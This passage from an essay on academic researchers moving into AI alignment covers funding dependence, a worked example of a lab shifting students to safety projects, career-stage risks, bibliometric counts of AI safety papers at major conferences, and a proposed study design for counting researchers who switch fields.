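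Government funding can also arrive late, which can harm lab members' careers. The Good Science Project discusses a study that tracked the employment of people in NIH-funded labs whose grants were eventually renewed, in some cases after a gap. It concludes that such gaps push some people out of biomedicine, or out of work, for reasons unrelated to merit.

A lab with several grants may not have several independent funders. Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and OpenAI all run their own funding calls and also support the Alignment Project. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the project's £27 million, so a lab that holds an Alignment Project award and studies OpenAI's models is indirectly taking money from the company it studies. The institute's reviewers provide some separation between the lab and OpenAI, but the lab should still disclose the connection in its papers.

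Funders can also influence a lab's choice of topics without asking for anything. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the popularity of mechanistic interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and allied grantmakers. This is a critic's opinion, but a lab that gets most of its money from one circle of donors will notice what they like. A professor can gauge the lab's dependence by calculating how many students it could still pay if its largest alignment funder withdrew. If that is fewer than it has promised to support, the lab should slow down, however good its research is.

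### An invented lab with six students

The lab in this example is invented, as are its numbers, except those taken from the funding rounds above. It studies how to measure the uncertainty in classifiers' predictions. Each of its six doctoral students submits two conference papers a year, and reviewers accept 40% of them, so the lab publishes an average of 4.8 papers a year (6 × 2 × 0.4).

The professor moves two projects to alignment in the first year. A third-year student begins testing whether a deception probe gives sensible confidence scores on unfamiliar conversations. A second-year student tests whether coding agents misreport their work more when it is hard to check. Two other students are about to finish and should stay on their current projects. The remaining two would rather keep their topics, and the professor doesn't press them to switch.

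**Papers.** The two who move have new literature to read, so each submits one paper instead of two, and its chance of acceptance is 25% instead of 40%. The lab's expected total falls from 4.8 papers to 3.7 (4 × 2 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.25), a loss of 23%. If the professor had moved all six, the total would have been 1.5, a loss of 69%.

**Grants.** An agency grant for research on uncertainty pays the third-year student. The professor asks the programme officer, who agrees that the probe project fits the grant. The second-year student's project clearly doesn't, but a university fellowship covers that student for another year. After that, the lab needs $90,000 a year. It applies to four funders. If each application had a 7.5% chance of success, as at the Alignment Project, and the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one award would be about 27% (1 − 0.925⁴). So before the project starts,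 the professor gets the department to agree to give the student a teaching post if all four applications fail.

The third-year student already has two papers on uncertainty in image classifiers and can make the probe study a third chapter. The thesis will hold together even if that chapter is modest. The second-year student has no fixed thesis topic, which makes the move easier but leaves less to fall back on. This student and the professor agree to decide after 12 months whether to continue, because switching back later than that could add a year to the degree.

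At the end of the year they need to know what to look for.

| | Reasons to speed up | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Results | A finding holds up on a second model | No finished experiment after 12 months |
| Outside readers | An alignment researcher uses the result or wants to collaborate | Specialists say the threat model makes no sense |
| Reviews | Reviewers argue about the evidence | Reviewers repeatedly point to earlier work the lab had missed |
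| Students | Another student asks to join | A student wants to return to the old topic |
| Money | An award covers a student until graduation | The project needs a grant that the lab hasn't won |

Rejection alone is weak evidence that the move is failing. With a 25% acceptance rate, reviewers would turn down both of the first year's papers 56% of the time (0.75²), even if the move was going as planned. The reviewers' comments are more informative than their decisions. A one-year award is also a weaker sign than it looks if the student needs three years of funding.

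### Professors, postdocs and students

| Position | What protects them | Main danger | A sensible start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured professor | A permanent job | Students bear most of the cost | One or two volunteers |
| Pre-tenure professor | Control over the lab's topics | Too few recognisable papers before the decision | A project that experts on the old topic would still respect |
| Postdoc | Research experience and few long-term commitments | The contract ends before the new work appears | One short project with an established alignment researcher |
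| Doctoral student | Time, and little earlier work to abandon | An adviser who can't judge the research | A co-adviser in the field |

A tenured professor is unlikely to lose their job if a new research direction fails, so they have good reason to take the first risk themselves. They could run a small experiment, or spend a sabbatical with a safety team as Bowman did, before asking students to change their plans.

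Timing matters more for a professor who doesn't yet have tenure. Someone in their second year has time to publish several alignment papers and become known to people who could write their tenure letters. Someone in their fifth year has almost no time for this, and would usually do better to keep the second project small until the tenure decision. An exception is a professor who expects to leave for a frontier lab, since employers there care less about whether a publication record looks coherent.

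Postdocs often have only a year or two, and their supervisor's grant usually determines the topic. A postdoc who wants a faculty job needs a record that makes sense to a hiring committee, so the alignment project should build on their earlier papers. One who wants to join a safety team gains more from a single good project and a reference from a researcher that team trusts.

Early doctoral students have the least to give up by changing topic, because they have little earlier work to leave behind. But they depend on their adviser for money, advice and references. An adviser who is new to alignment may not know that an idea has already failed, and a reference from that adviser will carry little weight with safety teams. Co-advising is a partial solution. On a page for the Future of Life Institute, written while he was at NYU, Bowman said he was open to co-advising students who cared about the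 same risks but wanted to use methods outside his group's. A student can ask for co-advising before changing topic, when it is still easy to say no.

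## What publication records show about movement into safety

Nobody keeps a register of researchers who have switched to alignment, but most researchers leave a public record of papers. Several groups have counted papers on AI safety as a whole, and all found rapid growth. The number can grow because established researchers switch to the field from other topics, but also because people already in it publish more or new people start their careers there.

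| What happens | More safety papers? | A new researcher? | A switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alignment researcher publishes four papers a year instead of two | Yes | No | No |
| A new doctoral student starts with a paper on lie detection | Yes | Yes | No |
| A professor with twelve papers a year co-writes one about jailbreaks | Yes | No | No |
| A robotics researcher moves to alignment for good and publishes on it | Yes | No | Yes |
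| An engineer joins an alignment team and publishes nothing | No | No | Yes |

A count of papers goes up in the first four cases and misses the fifth.

### Safety papers at three conferences

A 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers that the ML conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to put it into one of four classes: safety, reliability (including truthfulness and explanation), ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics.

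| Year | Safety's share | Number on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS yet) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The three conferences have similar shares of safety papers, so leaving out NeurIPS should affect the 2026 total much more than the 8.3% share. Conference growth explains very little of the increase in safety papers. At the 2019 share, the 2026 conferences would have accepted about 40 safety papers instead of 999.

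Interpretability has the most papers over the whole period (657), followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286). How many of the 2,328 safety papers are about alignment depends mainly on whether interpretability counts. Alignment training, scalable oversight, scheming and deception, AI control and agent foundations together have 691 papers, or 30%. Adding interpretability brings the total to 1,348, or 58%, though some interpretability authors may simply want to know how networks work.

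The classification leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears. It includes only nine papers on AI control in eight years, although Anthropic hires people to study the subject. A professor who joined a lab and began publishing on the company's website would drop out of this record when they switched.

### Growth from outside the safety organisations

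The researchers who classified the papers also searched the first page and acknowledgments of each safety paper for names on a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders. The list includes frontier labs as well as nonprofits such as MATS. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to at least one name on the list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text did, or about 16%. Linked papers increased by 145 and unlinked papers by 800, so unlinked papers made up about 85% of the growth.

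The search missed some links, but its makers estimate the loss at around 10% of affiliations, which would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%. For half of the papers to have had a link, the search would have to have missed it in 327 of those 477 papers, or more than two thirds. The 2019 share is much less certain, since one paper more or less would change it by 11 percentage points, but the 2026 share is low whatever the 2019 share was.

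This is decent evidence that established researchers have taken up safety topics. Because the three conferences accepted only 48 safety papers in 2022, few people had a record of publishing safety research there. The 804 unlinked papers of 2026 presumably had supervisors and other senior researchers among their authors, most of whom were probably working on something else in 2022.

But researchers can publish on a safety topic without switching to it. Suppose a professor of machine translation publishes twelve papers in 2026, and one of them, led by a first-year student, is about jailbreaks. The student is new to research and the professor still mainly studies translation, so neither has switched. Eight hundred papers like this one would produce the same statistics. The linked papers can also include work by people who switched. Alex Irpan spent eight years on robotics before moving to safety,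 but his safety papers count as linked because he works at Google DeepMind.

### A count of ten conferences

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences: the same three ML conferences, AAAI, three NLP conferences and three ethics conferences. Safety papers grew from 34 (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, and safety overtook ethics in 2025. The sharpest rise in safety papers came between 2023 and 2024, as it did at the three ML conferences.

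The two counts support each other less than they seem to, because both used DeepSeek models and almost identical classes. However, Silva and Oduro added a second stage, which dropped papers that treated safety only as a side issue and kept 2,182 of 3,172. A model from another family agreed with 85% of these decisions. Much of that agreement could have been chance, since most papers passed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46.

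The mix of topics also changed. Interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Agent foundations, the most theoretical topic, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Research on attacking or constraining models, which includes red-teaming, safeguards and alignment training, rose from 18% to 60%.

Hardly any topic shrank, but the newer ones grew much faster, so theory's share of papers fell. Agent foundations had about 6 papers in 2020 and about 8 in 2025, while interpretability went from about 19 to more than 400. This could be because most new authors came from NLP and adversarial robustness, where people already test and attack models, or because new students chose popular topics.

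The two counts differ even on which topic was largest in the early years. In the three-conference classification, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability was already well ahead in 2020. Silva and Oduro count attacks on image classifiers as reliability research, which probably explains part of the difference. The two counts include only 26 and 34 safety papers for 2020, so a few borderline decisions could explain much of the rest.

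### What Silva and Oduro think safety leaves out

Silva and Oduro mainly aim to criticise the field. They argue that safety research treats threats to humanity in general as catastrophes but racism, particularly anti-Black racism, as mere bias. About 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. About 94% of the safety papers use automated metrics, and about 1% study people.

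Silva and Oduro's sorting rules put most research on social bias in language models in the ethics class, which partly explains why the safety class has little about race. They acknowledge this and look for evidence that doesn't depend on the classes. The best evidence is the wording of the papers. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only 3 describe the racial harm in the language of safety. Several of the others found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, harm speakers of African American English, but still presented this as an ethics problem.

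The counts are good evidence of a gap in what the field publishes, but weak evidence of its cause. Silva and Oduro trace the gap to the intellectual roots of the safety movement, which critics connect with eugenics. The counts also fit a simpler explanation, which is that ethics conferences already welcomed research on race, so its authors had no reason to relabel it.

Silva and Oduro also found few papers on the dangers the field is best known for. Control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk account for 28 papers in total, or 1.3%. Labs and nonprofits do much of this work and often publish it elsewhere, so the real imbalance is probably smaller.

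Researchers moving from fairness may find it useful that safety papers rarely include audits (0.4%) or evidence from deployed systems (0.8%). Someone who knows how to conduct audits or collect such evidence would have little competition.

### How much the definition matters

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes data on research worldwide, counts safety papers far more broadly. It trained a model to search hundreds of millions of articles for anything commonly associated with AI safety or security. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Safety research grew 312% over that period but still made up only about 2% of AI research.

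An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, also put safety's share of AI research at 2%, for 2017 to 2022. Its prominent research clusters included data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias, much of which Silva and Oduro would put under ethics or reliability. Safety research as ETO defines it grew about as fast as the rest of AI research until 2023. The narrower counts show safety's share of the leading conferences growing, mostly since 2023.

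*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used an intermediate definition of safety that includes robustness, uncertainty and explainability.

| Count | Research covered | What counts as safety | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ML conferences | 55,794 papers, 2019–2026 | Mainly risks from highly capable systems | 2,328 (4.2%) |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 papers, 2020–2025 | Much the same, if safety is a main aim | 2,182 (3.1%) |
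| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 papers, 2020–2025 | Also robustness, uncertainty and explainability | 2,874 (2.8%), without mixed papers |
| ETO | Articles with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | Anything commonly linked to AI safety or security | About 45,000 (about 2% of AI research) |

The shares in the middle two rows are close, but they are based on mostly different papers. Silva and Oduro could match 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, and put only 27.3% of them in the safety class. They put 31.0% in reliability and 32.1% in general ML. The two studies agreed on 81.1% of the ethics papers, so the disagreement is specific to safety.

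Whether an individual counts as having moved into safety can also depend on the definition. Suppose a researcher spent ten years on uncertainty in image classifiers and now studies when a lie detector should report low confidence. Under Roytburg and Miller's definition, they were a safety researcher all along and so can't have moved into the field, but under Silva and Oduro's they did.

### Who works with whom

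Roytburg and Miller mainly wanted to know whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They searched the papers of twelve conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. A paper with keywords from only one list counted as pure safety or pure ethics, and the 609 papers (9.5%) with keywords from both counted as mixed. They classified each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers together.

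Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller describe this as a schism. But their other figures suggest that the 83.1% leaves out the mixed authors, who were 51% of the authors in the network. Of the safety authors' collaborations, 73.5% were with other safety authors, and the corresponding figure for ethics was 68.2%. If the only other partners are authors from the opposite group, each collaboration across the divide goes with 2.77 within safety (0.735/0.265) and 2.14 within ethics (0.682/0.318), and

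(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

which is exactly the published figure. So specialists mostly work with their own kind, but about half of the people who publish repeatedly aren't specialists by this measure. Not all of them are true bridges, since an author of ten safety papers would become mixed by using one ethics keyword.

The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. Co-authorship networks usually depend on a few very active people, whatever the subject. Roytburg and Miller also found that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other in five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels, which is better evidence that the fields are separate, though the gap is modest.

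The papers show a sharper divide between safety and ethics. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to rate how much papers in each field engage with the other. Of 3,555 papers, including preprints from safety labs, 95.4% did not engage with the other field, and 59 seriously tried to connect the two. The 95.4% figure overstates the divide, because a paper on probing, for example, has no particular reason to discuss the politics of AI ethics.

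These data don't show which researchers moved into safety, because they don't distinguish an author with three fairness papers from 2020 and three alignment papers from 2025 from someone who has always done both. The separation between fairness and safety research still makes it less likely that fairness researchers wrote most of the new safety papers.

### Studies that follow individual researchers

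No published study seems to have followed individual researchers into AI safety. The pivot penalty research measured how far scientists move but didn't examine moves into safety separately. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares five subfields on measures that include author mobility, but safety isn't one of them.

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) labelled 3.7 million computer scientists as working in AI, systems or theory, according to the most common subject of their papers in each active year. They counted a move whenever the label changed from one active year to the next. Of 918,862 moves, 53.81% were into AI, and moderately established mid-career researchers were the most likely to make them.

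A researcher who alternates each year between AI and systems would add a move every year, half of them into AI, without settling in either field. The 53.81% figure is therefore less informative than another finding by Lu and colleagues, that AI gained more people than it lost in every year. Their categories are also far too coarse to show movement into safety, because someone who leaves computer vision for alignment is still in AI.

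### A method to borrow

In *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, Jurgens (2026) followed established authors to see whether NLP researchers were taking their papers to general ML conferences. The same method would suit a study of movement into safety, though Jurgens tracked where people publish rather than what they study.

Jurgens started with 320,775 authors, of whom 50,552 had published at a relevant conference between 2015 and 2020. Of those, 5,403 had at least three NLP papers that made up half or more of their output. Jurgens kept the 4,181 who also published on NLP after 2020 and compared each author's papers from 2021 to 2026 with their earlier ones. On average, the share of an author's papers at general ML venues rose by 8.6 percentage points.

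Newcomers can't account for that result because they have no earlier papers to compare. Jurgens studied them separately, using 3,568 people with at least three first-author NLP papers. Of those who started in 2019, 84% published their first three mostly at NLP venues, compared with 74% of those who started in 2024. Newcomers and established authors moved in the same direction in NLP, but they might not in safety.

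### A design for counting switches

A study of switches into safety could use these settings.

| Part of the study | Choice |
|---|---|
| Earlier period | 2019–2022 |
| Later period | 2024–2026 |
| Cohort | At least five papers in the earlier period, no more than a fifth of them on safety, and at least four papers on any subject in the later period |
| Switch | At least half of the later papers are on safety, and they appear in at least two different years |
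| Partial move | More safety papers than before, but less than half of the later total |
| Comparison groups | Similar authors who stayed, and authors who moved to another growing topic |
| New entrants | First paper in 2023 or later, counted separately |

Jurgens's last filter is unsuitable for this cohort because it removes anyone who stopped publishing on NLP, which may include people who have fully switched to alignment. The design therefore accepts later papers on any subject. It also needs preprints and lab publications as well as conference papers. It leaves out 2023, when many people would have been finishing old projects while starting new ones. The 2026 classification already covers both periods for the three large ML conferences, so the main work there would be connecting papers to authors.

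Jurgens called an author a migrator if their share of papers at NLP venues fell by at least 10 percentage points. That threshold is far too low for identifying a change of topic, because a professor with one jailbreak paper in ten would qualify. A threshold of half of all later papers would be closer to what people mean by a main topic. Professors put their names on many student projects, so the study should also analyze first-author and last-author papers alone, as Jurgens did. A second run that counts only alignment papers would measure moves into alignment specifically.

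The study could compare researchers who switched to safety with those who moved to other topics and with those who stayed. If 3% of the cohort switched to safety and 6% moved to video generation over the same years, safety would be attracting fewer people than another fashionable topic. The study could also match each switcher to someone who stayed in the same subfield, with a similar career length and output, then check whether the switcher was more likely to have written a paper with a safety researcher beforehand. Bowman and Aaronson both had personal contacts in the field, and this second comparison would show whether that is common.

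Once the study has each author's publication history, it can break down the yearly counts of safety papers by type of lead author: established safety researcher, newcomer, switcher or occasional visitor. It should count first and last authors separately, because a paper's first author may be a new student and its last author a professor who has just switched to safety.

### Likely errors

Few researchers switch to safety, so even a good classifier could produce many false switches. Suppose it wrongly labels 5% of non-safety papers as safety papers, and a study counts anyone with two or more later safety papers as a switcher. If the errors are independent, an author who stays outside safety and writes four later papers has about a 1.4% chance of two or more wrong labels. In a cohort of 10,000 authors with four later papers each, of whom 300 really switched, that adds about 136 false switchers.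 Even if the study found all 300 real ones, nearly a third of its 436 apparent switchers would be false.

A model that misclassifies one of an author's papers is likely to misclassify the next, so real errors would probably cluster by author. The model may also wrongly include papers more often than it wrongly excludes them. When Silva and Oduro checked 30 screening decisions on which two models disagreed, the study's model had been wrong in 18, each time by keeping a paper it should have dropped. In Jurgens's study, about a fifth of the general ML conference papers that the classifier labeled as NLP were about something else. The best remedy is for people to read the later abstracts of every apparent switcher, which in this example means about 1,700.

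Two researchers with the same name can also look like one person who changed field. Lu and colleagues checked 100 authors by hand and found that their records were 96% accurate. That is accurate enough for a study of millions of people, but the 4% error rate is larger than the 3% switching rate assumed here. Checking apparent switchers against their own web pages would catch most of these errors.

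Work can also change category without changing much, which is a harder problem. Silva and Oduro's rules classify attacks on image classifiers as reliability research and attacks on language models as safety research. A robustness researcher who moved from one to the other because language models have become standard would count as having switched. Human readers could record whether the later papers address a different threat, but they would sometimes disagree.

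The study would also miss people who stop publishing. Suppose the original cohort had 12,000 people and 2,000 of them have too few later papers to classify. If none of the 2,000 switched, the true rate is 2.5% (300 of 12,000). If a tenth of them switched, perhaps by joining labs that publish little, it is 4.2% (500 of 12,000). Looking up the current jobs of a random 200 of these people would narrow this range with little effort.

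Finally, three years is a short time for judging whether a change is lasting. Someone who published safety papers in 2025 and 2026 may be back on their old topic by 2028. Repeating the study then with the same authors would show how many stayed in safety.
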